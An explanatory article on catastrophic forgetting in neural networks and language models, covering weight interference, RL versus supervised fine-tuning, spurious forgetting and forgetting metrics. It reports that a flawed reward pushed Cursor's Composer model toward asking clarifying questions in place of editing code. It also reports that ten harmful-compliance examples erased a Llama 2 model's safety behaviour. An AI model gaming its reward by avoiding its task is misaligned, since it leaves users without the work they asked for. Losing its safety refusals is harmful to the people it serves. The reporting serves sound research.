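# Loss of Competence in AI Systems After Exposure to Unfamiliar or Low-Quality Data

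## What does it mean for an AI system to get worse by taking in data?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can become worse at a job it already did well after it takes in new data. A language model that writes good code may write worse code after its developer trains it further on legal contracts. An image classifier that recognises road signs reliably may begin to confuse them after it has adjusted itself to several weeks of fog. In both examples, the system gets worse at its core task, even though the task itself has not changed. A core task is the work that developers trained a system to do and that it did well before the new data arrived.

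Both examples can occur with good data. The contracts may be accurate and well written, and the fog was real weather. Poor data, such as spam or mislabeled photographs, may also do harm, perhaps for different reasons. In the most severe form of the problem, a model's performance on earlier tasks falls sharply when it trains on new ones. Researchers first saw this more than 35 years ago, in very small networks, and named it catastrophic forgetting.

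### Weights, training and context

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large webs of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs become useful. A snapshot of the weights therefore captures what a model knows, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn* (2026). The same weights serve every skill, so an adjustment that makes a model better at handling contracts can make it worse at handling code.

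A language model gets its weights in stages. In pretraining it works through an enormous body of text and predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how language models can go on learning, write the quantity that this training reduces as

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where T is the length of the text and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Nothing in the formula separates a good text from a bad one. Training moves the model towards whatever text it receives.

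Fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, to teach a task or a behaviour. In one variety, reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own attempts and strengthens the ones that scored well. Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on new raw text after the model is finished. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the makers of the code editor Cursor used both methods for their model Composer 2.5. They took the public weights of another company's model, Kimi 2.5, pretrained them further on a large dataset of code, and fine-tuned the result with reinforcement learning.

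A trained model's answer depends on its weights and its context, which is everything it reads for that answer: instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and any stored notes inserted by the surrounding software. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes the model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), a probability distribution over outputs that depends on the weights θ and the context c. If a model of fixed design answers the same question worse than before, and the difference isn't due to chance, then either θ or c has changed.

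### How data gets in, and whether it can be taken out again

New data can affect a model's weights through deliberate training or automatic adjustment during use. It can also enter the context when the model reads it.

The plainest case is deliberate training, in which a developer runs continued pretraining or fine-tuning on a chosen dataset and ends up with new weights. Deleting the dataset afterwards has no effect on the model, which no longer uses it. The dataset's influence is spread across a vast number of slightly altered weights and mixed with the influence of everything else the model was trained on. To get the old behaviour back, the developer has to return to a saved copy of the earlier weights or do more training.

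With automatic adjustment, the system updates its weights from the inputs it receives in service, usually without anyone reviewing the individual examples. It may learn from users' reactions, such as whether a listener skips a song, or from its own predictions on unlabelled inputs. The latter method, called test-time adaptation, can cause prediction collapse, in which a classifier gives nearly every input one of a few labels. Whether the effect outlasts the data depends on the design. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that most methods that train a language model at test time do so for one input, one task or a fixed set of tasks, then reset the weights, which removes the change. Other methods keep updating over a stream of inputs, so changes from each batch carry over to the next.

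Reading a text does not change a model's weights, so in principle the effect ends when the text leaves the context, as it does when a new conversation starts. Stored memory can make the effect last longer. Many assistants keep notes from past conversations in a separate database and copy the relevant ones into later contexts. OpenAI warns users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and that they must also clear the information out of summaries, archived chats, files and connected apps. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes dreaming, a scheduled process the company sells to developers, which reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns from them and tidies the memory store. A lesson extracted this way, right or wrong, may keep appearing in the context after the original text is gone.

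An AI system can forget even when its weights don't change. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere took Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through three unrelated jobs in a fixed order: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and answering questions about biology. One of the methods they compared, GEPA, leaves the weights alone. It rewrites the model's standing instructions by trial and error and carries the rewritten prompt into the next job. Performance on the finance questions rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then fell nearly to its starting level after the biology stage. The loss was severe, but anyone who had kept the finance prompt could have reversed it by restoring that prompt.

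Some designs fall between training and reading. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that store new information in an extra set of parameters, which is added to the model when it runs. Because the information is stored as parameters, a user cannot delete a line from the memory as they could from a written note. But if the original weights stayed fixed, removing the extra parameters restores the original model.

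### Unfamiliar data and low-quality data

Unfamiliar data, usually called out-of-distribution data, comes from a different distribution than the system's training data, whatever its quality. A distribution is a pattern of what is common and what is rare. In English newspapers, for example, the word "the" is common and Python code is rare. Low-quality data, or junk data, has little useful content or has wrong content, whether or not the system has seen similar data before. Unfamiliarity therefore depends on the model. A Finnish textbook can be unfamiliar to one model and familiar to another, but its quality is the same for both.

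For a model that learned mostly from English web pages, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Sound | Low-quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A new and accurate encyclopaedia article in English | Clickbait and spam of the kind the web is full of |
| **Unfamiliar** | A careful textbook in a language missing from the training data | A garbled scan of that textbook, with half the words wrong |

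A developer who filters new data for quality will remove spam and garbled scans but keep a good textbook, even if its subject is unfamiliar to the system. That filter is enough if only low-quality data makes the system worse, but it won't prevent any damage the textbook does by being unfamiliar.

Experiments often confuse unfamiliar data with low-quality data. Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a model on short viral posts and another on long articles, and the first copy comes out worse at reasoning. The posts had less substance than the articles, but they also differed in length, topic and tone, so the researcher can't tell which difference mattered. Comparing a model trained on a textbook with one trained on a garbled scan of the same textbook would come closer to isolating quality, though garbling also makes the text less familiar. The formal definition of continual learning in Chen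 and colleagues doesn't help separate the two, because it gives each task t an input distribution, p(Xₜ), that differs from every other task's, but has no term for data quality.

### Input drift and failure to learn

A system can also do worse without taking in anything. As habits, prices and laws change, an unchanged model gets inputs that it no longer suits. This is input drift, and it can be fast. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work at the video company Kuaishou, describes how the scene on screen or the products on sale in live-stream advertising may change within minutes.

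Researchers can detect drift by testing an unchanged model on inputs from different periods. A model that has merely gone out of date scores lower on this month's inputs but as well as ever on last year's. To detect learned damage, researchers can compare the system's scores on the same test before and after it took in the data.

A second experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* illustrates the difference between drift and damage from an update. The researchers took copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026, all later than the model's original training data. They picked out facts that changed from one copy to the next and facts that stayed the same throughout. A model that nobody updates will tend to get the changed facts wrong, which is drift. If a model begins to miss the unchanged facts after an update, the update has damaged it.

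A model can also go through the update and still give the old answer, which the paper calls catastrophic memorizing. A more general version is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes poor at learning anything new. Old skills survive in both cases, so neither is the kind of loss at issue here, although a single average score over old and new tasks can make them look like it.

In practice, drift can lead to damage, because the usual response to drift is more training, and training can make a model lose something it had learned. The streaming service Tubi retrains its recommender every day on recent viewing to keep up with its audience, according to *TubiFM* (2026). Ye and colleagues warn that continuous reinforcement learning on live feedback keeps a model current but can destabilise it by repeatedly disturbing the behaviour it learned earlier. Their system applies reinforcement learning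 only at intervals, with ordinary training in between.

### How deployed systems take in new material in 2026

The big general-purpose chat models still take in new material mainly by reading it. Transformer reported in January 2026 that a frontier model's weights stay fixed once it is deployed, and that telling the model it did a good job doesn't change them. In late October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static", with knowledge that stops at a fixed date.

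The use of memory in AI systems has grown. OpenAI lets ChatGPT add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* reports that Meta's newest models have an "active memory" that carries details from one conversation to the next. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that the feedback agents collect in their ordinary work is enough for them to learn from while their weights stay frozen.

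A model can improve a great deal from data in its context, without any change to its weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.5-9B streams of related tasks, 109 in all, in four settings that included a code repository and a database. Keeping past attempts in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it only to 51.6%. However, agents with past attempts in context often skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand, and the weight updates helped restore those habits. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes optimists about current methods who argue that if a context could hold six months of experience in a job, there might be no need to update weights from deployment at all. Results like these lend some support to that view.

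However, some widely used products, including language models, do update their weights from live use. Cursor's completion model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of its training scheme, in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. Training on these scores therefore teaches the model to show nothing when acceptance is unlikely. Releasing a new version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain calls this approach unusual and says most other providers release a new model only every few months.

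By March 2026 the company was doing something similar with Composer, its larger coding model, and releasing new versions as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests for lost ability before release, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a comparison on live users, programmers kept slightly more of the model's edits and complained slightly less. But the model got no penalty for code it did not write, so training strengthened a habit of asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the company had not noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward. The model had begun to get worse at its main task, editing code, because of a flaw in how the company scored users' responses,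 not because anyone had fed it bad code.

Recommenders update even faster. Yandex Music's model receives new weights every 10 minutes, and according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), a listening event, such as skipping a song, typically takes 45 minutes to be reflected in the model in service.

Chat models may also start to update their weights from use. The Google post from October proposes a scheduled offline "sleep" phase that moves what a model picked up during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the design as research that has not yet shipped. Opening a new conversation with such a model would no longer be enough to bring back the old model.

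## Why does training on new data damage old skills?

### The discovery of catastrophic interference

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to do sums with the number one. It practised 17 of them, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. They then trained it on 17 sums with the number two and kept testing it on the ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work on the problem, reports that the score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the twos. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of the old sums right.

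The new sums were correct and resembled the old ones, and two of them (1 + 2 and 2 + 1) had appeared in the first set. McCloskey and Cohen named the effect catastrophic interference to distinguish it from the ordinary interference seen in human memory. In a classic experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They lost the old pairs gradually, while a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task lost them almost at once.

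When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on both lists together, however, it learned both without trouble. The network therefore had enough capacity for all the pairs, and the loss came from learning the lists one after the other. To reduce the interference, they tried adding units, changing the size of the training steps, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the connections, but none of these changes reduced it enough.

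A year later, *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reported the same rapid loss in networks meant to model how people recognise things they have studied. As they learned more, these networks could also get worse at telling studied items from new ones.

French's review attributes catastrophic interference to the sharing of weights. This sharing also lets a network generalise, because what it learns from one example affects its answers to similar ones. French had proposed making fewer units respond to each input, so that different memories would overlap less. This reduced interference, but the network also generalised less well.

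### A network with two weights

A network with two weights is enough to show how the damage happens. For an input x = (x₁, x₂), the network outputs w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0). The weights w = (1, 0) achieve this exactly. The new task is to output 0 for the input (1, 1). Training on the new task starts from the old weights, with which the network outputs 1 for (1, 1).

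Let the loss be half the squared difference between the output and the target. Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is then the error multiplied by the input. Here that is 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). Training moves the weights a short way against the gradient, and with a step size of 0.5 the result is

w = (1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

The output for the new input is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is correct. But the output for the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

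The weights (1, −1) would have satisfied both tasks, but training did not reach them because the new example did not favor them over other weights that fit it. Both parts of the new input were active, so the step split the correction equally between the two weights, even though the old answer depended entirely on the first. If the old example had stayed in the training data, it would have pushed the first weight back up whenever it fell, and training would have settled at (1, −1). Replay, which mixes old data into new, relies on this effect.

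The damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. One step on the new example changes the old output by

−η × e × (x_new · x_old)

where η is the step size and e is the error on the new example. In this case the change is −0.5 × 1 × 1 = −0.5. If the new input had been (0, 1), the dot product would have been zero and the old answer would have survived intact. Overlap can also help. Had training started from (1.5, −0.5), where the old output is too high, the same step would have brought it down to the correct value of 1.

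### Why a well-trained model is exposed

In a larger model, researchers can ask the same question about the old loss as a whole. Write g_old and g_new for the gradients of the old and new losses, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. After one small step on the new data,

L_old(w − η g_new) ≈ L_old(w) − η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H g_new)

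The dot product term measures gradient interference. Training on the new data also lowers the old loss if the two gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. The last term, for curvature, grows with how sharply the old loss curves upward in the direction of the step.

A model that has fully learned the old task sits at the bottom of such a valley, where g_old is close to zero. The dot product is then close to zero whatever the new data are, so the change in the old loss depends mainly on curvature. Curvature can't be negative at the bottom of a valley, so a small step can only raise the old loss or leave it unchanged.

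The two-weight network follows this exactly. At (1, 0) the old error is zero, so g_old is zero. The old loss curves along the first weight and is flat along the second, so the curvature term is ½ × 0.25 × 1 = 0.125, which equals the old loss after the step, ½ × (0.5 − 1)². Moving to (1, −1) would have left the old loss at zero, because it changes only the second weight.

Gradient interference returns as soon as the model leaves the bottom of the valley, because the old gradient is no longer zero and now opposes the new training. With a step size of 0.25, the first step in the example raises the old loss by about 0.031, all of it from curvature. The second raises it by about 0.039, even though the new error has halved by then, and most of this rise comes from the conflict between the gradients. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025)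 mapped a language model's losses at the start of training on a new task and found that the gradients for the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions.

When a large model trains on new data, some old skills can improve while others get worse. Pretraining lowers the average loss over a wide range of text, and a model can be near the minimum of that average without being near the minimum for each skill. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on seven tasks each and tested every resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Across the 126 comparisons with the original models, scores rose by at least three percentage points in 55, fell by at least three in 30, and changed by less than that in 41. However, 13 of the 14 fine-tuned models collapsed on at least one benchmark.

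Models also differ in how easily an update disturbs them. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites work by Springer and colleagues which found that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune. More training on the old data therefore doesn't necessarily make old skills harder to disrupt. The expansion also holds only for small steps. French's review describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change in the weights wrecks earlier learning, and the expansion would not predict them.

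### Does the size of the change predict the loss?

To use the expansion, a developer needs the old data, or at least a list of the skills worth protecting. For a general-purpose model, it is unclear where that list would end. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, therefore looked for a predictor of forgetting that a developer can measure on the new task alone.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers supplied by someone else. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, in both ways on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in a simulator. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas including common sense, general knowledge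 and programming, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

A method that learns less might also forget less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new and old tasks. With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks hardly changed as performance on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only when scores on old tasks fell. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses on other tasks.

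The quantity that best predicted the loss was the KL divergence between the base model (the model before the update) and the fine-tuned one. For an input x, it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

where π₀(y | x) and π(y | x) are the probabilities that the base model and the fine-tuned model give to the answer y. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the fine-tuned model abandons answers that the base model favoured. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over inputs from the new task.

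They tested the idea most thoroughly in a toy setting. They trained a three-layer network to sort pictures of clothing and to judge whether handwritten digits were odd or even, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how well it still sorted the clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the results for supervised and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34% and 58%, and changes in the network's internal activity for a little over half. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. They attribute the remaining variation to noisy estimates of divergence and accuracy.

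Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to test the cause directly. They calculated which set of fully correct labels would change the network's outputs least, then used these "oracle" labels for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters and that reinforcement learning itself provides no special protection against forgetting. But they ran this test only on the toy task, where they could calculate the ideal labels.

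Reinforcement learning may stay close to the base model because it trains on on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained. Suppose that any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and that the base model answers "4" with probability 60%, "2" with 20% and some odd digit with 20%. Discarding the wrong answers leaves "4" at 75% and "2" at 25%. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is nearest to the base model, with a divergence of ln 1.25, or about 0.22. If a human labeller wrote "2" every time, the answers would be just as correct, but the divergence would be ln 5, or about 1.61.

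Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for simplified models with a reward of one or zero. Their theorem, like the example, uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from the new model to the base model. In the toy setting, the divergence measured this way predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

They say they have no mechanism to explain why a large divergence on the new task should harm old ones. Such a mechanism would have to account for cases like the two-weight network, where the weights (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1) give exactly the same output for the new input, but only the first pair damages the old answer. No measurement on the new task can tell the two pairs apart. So if the divergence predicts forgetting in real models, it must be because of how training usually spreads a change from new inputs to old ones, and this may vary from case to case.

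### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Later results suggest that it does vary. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two kinds of training on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on an arithmetic puzzle, supervised fine-tuning raised its puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points and the average on other tasks by half a point.

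The link with KL divergence was looser, however. Across models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. A straight line through those points would account for about 27% of the variation. The figure isn't directly comparable with the R² of 0.71, which comes from a curved fit, and Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from just 100 examples. Still, some individual cases are hard to dismiss as noise:

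| Model and new task | Training | KL divergence | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Supervised, on the base model's own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, following instructions | Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzle | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

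On the general-knowledge task, the model that diverged more from its original version lost less of its old skills. The puzzle model diverged more than any other model in the table and lost none, although divergences from different tasks may not be on the same scale.

Results from training on the base model's own correct answers are also hard to reconcile with the explanation in *RL's Razor*. By the reasoning about the picture of a 4, these answers come from the always-correct distribution nearest to the base model, so a model that learned it faithfully would stay close to the base model. But after two passes over a fixed set of such answers, the models had moved far from the base model and forgotten a great deal. Forgetting fell sharply when Chen and colleagues had the model write fresh answers at the start of every pass. Evidently, a model can forget even when the target distribution is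 nearby, because repeated training on the same old answers can push it past the target.

In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. This matters for unfamiliar data, on which a model's own attempts may be poor.

A third account comes from *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as crediting negative examples, the wrong answers that reinforcement learning pushes a model away from. The June 2026 version of the paper instead credits selective updates. GRPO, the method that Lai and colleagues studied most closely, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.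 If the answers are all right or all wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the question adds nothing to the update. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the supplied answer even when the model already answers well or has no chance of doing so.

Lai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. With supervised fine-tuning, final scores on the seven tasks averaged 10.4 points below their best, compared with 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, the score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after supervised fine-tuning but rose slightly, to 48.3%, after GRPO. The comparison somewhat overstates GRPO's advantage, because its step size was a tenth of the one used for supervised fine-tuning and it had learned much less on some tasks. On questions about medical images, it finished at 41.3%, compared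 with 62.2% for supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning might protect old skills through its negative examples or its selective updates, and experiments have tested both explanations. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version that ignores wrong answers, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Adding wrong answers to training on a fixed dataset led to about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Negative examples therefore don't explain the protection, at least on the chemistry task they used. Chen and colleagues tried REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers within a group and so keeps training on questions the model already gets right. It also caused little forgetting, though the model learned less of the new task.

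These results count against only half of what Lai and colleagues propose. Every on-policy method with a reward of one or zero still skips questions the model never answers correctly, unless it also learns from failures, because it has no correct answer to strengthen. Some of the benefit of on-policy data may therefore come from leaving out the hardest questions. But when Lai and colleagues removed such questions before training with GRPO, average forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5, the opposite of what we would expect if those questions caused the forgetting. The evidence best supports on-policy data as the source of the protection, but why it protects is still unclear.

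### Has the model lost the skill, or does it just not use it?

All these experiments count a skill as forgotten when the model gives worse answers. The information behind the old answers may still be in the weights, even if the usual questions no longer bring it out. In early work described in French's review, Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have forgotten everything, and the networks often recovered the old material very quickly. Later work found cases in which the loss was not limited to the models' answers.

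In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed an explanation for why language models do worse on old tasks after fine-tuning. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a model has many ways of responding and must infer from the prompt which one the task calls for. Fine-tuning makes it more likely to infer the wrong one. A carefully chosen prompt can then recover the old ability without changing the weights, which would be impossible if training had erased it.

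Zheng and colleagues tested the idea with brief retraining. They trained a language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. That drop seems too fast for the training to have erased so many separate facts.

Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model from different moments on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining half could restore the model's ability to answer this kind of question, but it did not contain the answers to the test questions. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and copies from the end of training recovered to 96%, so almost all the facts had survived. The researchers call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to the loss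 of task alignment, their term for the ability to apply knowledge to a particular kind of question.

They also trained a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that made it comply with harmful requests, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusal brought the score back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because refusing is a simple behaviour that the model might have learned afresh from ten examples.

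### Forgetting that reverses itself

An old skill can partly return while the model trains only on new data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. The possible answers, such as home towns, were split into two halves, one for each group. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. The model's recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, only the slow decline appeared.

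Their explanation extends the formula from the two-weight network. Let k_a stand for the model's representation of an old question and k_b for its representation of a new one. The internal state h_a, from which the model reads off the old answer, changes during training at the rate

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

where n is the number of new facts and δ_b is the gradient of the loss on new fact b with respect to its own internal state. As before, the effect on an old answer depends on the error on the new example and on the overlap between the two inputs.

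Questions about home towns are similar, so each new question overlaps with every old one by a similar amount. If the new answers also lie in the same half, the errors push all the old states in the same direction. The model begins to favour that half for everybody and becomes less likely to give the answers for group A. But because the old states have moved together, the differences between them, which hold the individual facts, remain.

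The recovery comes from a standard component of language models that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. As the shared shift grows, this rescaling shrinks the part of the state that is specific to each fact. At first this doesn't harm the new answers, because the model hasn't learned them yet. Once it has, the shrinking interferes with them too, and training on the new facts reverses the shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

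They repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text, and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned details, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. Recall did not recover when they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues think this is because the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not undo it. They studied only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts differ in other ways. If they are right, spontaneous recovery will be uncommon in practice, because most real data contain regularities of this kind.

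Even so, Palit and colleagues restored most of the lost facts in both experiments by removing the single direction in each weight matrix that accounted for the most change during training. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

### Slow erosion

The slow decline looks more like real erasure. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked it in a model trained on an artificial language whose rules they fully knew. In one version, each symbol could expand in six ways, and the fine-tuning text contained only three of them. The model soon stopped producing the other three. But when they appeared in its input, it still interpreted them correctly and used them to predict what came next. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

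Luo and colleagues attribute the late loss to random noise in the weight updates, which slowly accumulates after the model has finished adapting. The time before the model stops producing the old forms is inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The time before it stops understanding them is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. With updates a tenth of the size, the first loss would take 10 times as many steps and the second 100 times as many. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between the two losses in a model that they trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

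Abro and Tahir also blame accumulated noise. For each weight matrix, they kept the few directions in which fine-tuning had made the largest changes and discarded the many small ones. On the benchmarks that fine-tuning had damaged, this recovered about 81% of the lost score on average, and the models kept about 97% of their accuracy on the new task. Palit and colleagues, by contrast, repaired models by removing the largest direction of change. These results seem to conflict, but the two groups used different models and data and tested different abilities, and a shared shift may dominate in one case and diffuse noise in the other.

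Both repairs also need a copy of the original weights to work out what training changed. Undoing part of that change restores some of the original model, so a recovered skill may not have survived in the damaged one. If the retraining examples don't reveal the test answers, brief retraining is a better test of whether a skill survived, because it starts from the damaged weights alone.

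## How is the loss measured?

Researchers usually report forgetting as a drop in an average score, which hides losses that are offset by gains. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before an update and 700 afterwards. It may have lost 100 correct answers and gained none, or lost 250 and gained 150. The average falls by 10 percentage points either way, but the update changed the result on 400 questions in the second case, compared with 100 in the first.

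Gains don't make up for losses when the questions test separate facts. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another. They therefore compare a model's answers question by question. Let aᵢ be 1 if the model gets question i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Over N questions, forgetting (F) and backward transfer (BT) are

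F = (1/N) × the number of questions with aᵢ = 1 before and aᵢ = 0 after

BT = (1/N) × the number of questions with aᵢ = 0 before and aᵢ = 1 after

The drop in the average is F − BT, so the average can stay near its old level even when F is large, provided BT is about as large. If 180 answers in the example are newly wrong and 80 are newly right, F is 18% and BT is 8%, but the average falls by only 10 points.

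### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. A model may guess a question correctly before the update and guess it wrongly afterwards, without having known the answer at either time. To estimate how often this happens, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the k options. Each guess is then right with probability 1/k, so there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. If ā is the average score, the share of questions the model gets right by luck is

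x = (1 − ā)/(k − 1)

With four options, the 200 wrong answers before the update imply about 67 lucky ones, and the 300 wrong answers afterwards imply 100. Harmon and colleagues multiply the chance of a lucky answer at one time by the chance of a wrong answer at the other:

F_chance = [(1 − ā_before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − ā_after)

BT_chance = (1 − ā_before) × [(1 − ā_after)/(k − 1)]

Both chance terms are 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 2%. Subtracting them gives corrected values of 16% for forgetting (F) and 6% for backward transfer (BT). The two chance terms are always equal, so the correction leaves the difference between F and BT at 10 points, unless a corrected value is negative and is replaced with zero.

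A model can't forget what it never knew, so each measure also has a ceiling:

F_max = (k × ā_before − 1)/(k − 1)

BT_max = (k × ā_after − 1)/(k − 1)

These are the shares of questions that the model truly knew before and after the update, with zero again as the minimum. Here they are 73.3% and 60%. By this estimate the model lost 16 of the 73.3 points it could have lost, or a little over a fifth of what it knew. A weak model may show little forgetting only because it knew little to begin with, so the ceiling matters when researchers compare models.

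The correction is probably too small because it treats questions the model guessed correctly before the update as no harder than average afterwards. A model that had to guess an answer before the update will often have to guess it again. If it had to guess again on all 67 questions it had guessed correctly, it would get three quarters of them wrong. About 50 questions would then become wrong by luck, instead of 20, and corrected forgetting would be 13% instead of 16%. The correction also assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the options, which may not hold if, for example, an update makes the model choose option A more often.

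Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against one that needs no model of guessing. They ran each test with at least three random seeds, which vary the model's sampled answers, and counted a question only when pairs of runs agreed on its result both before and after the update. The two measures were highly correlated across tests. This supports using the corrected F to rank updates by how much damage they do, but a correlation can't show that the values of F are accurate.

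Neither measure shows that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Some answers scored as forgotten were correct but in a form that the scoring software could not read. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that put the right answer inside a program, as a variable to print. They also measured heavy forgetting in models specialised by continued pretraining when the test prompt was chat-style and had no worked examples, but much of it disappeared once the prompt included a few examples of the expected format. Having a second language model read the answers reduced the apparent loss in the most extreme case but did not change the overall trends.

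### How small a loss can a test detect?

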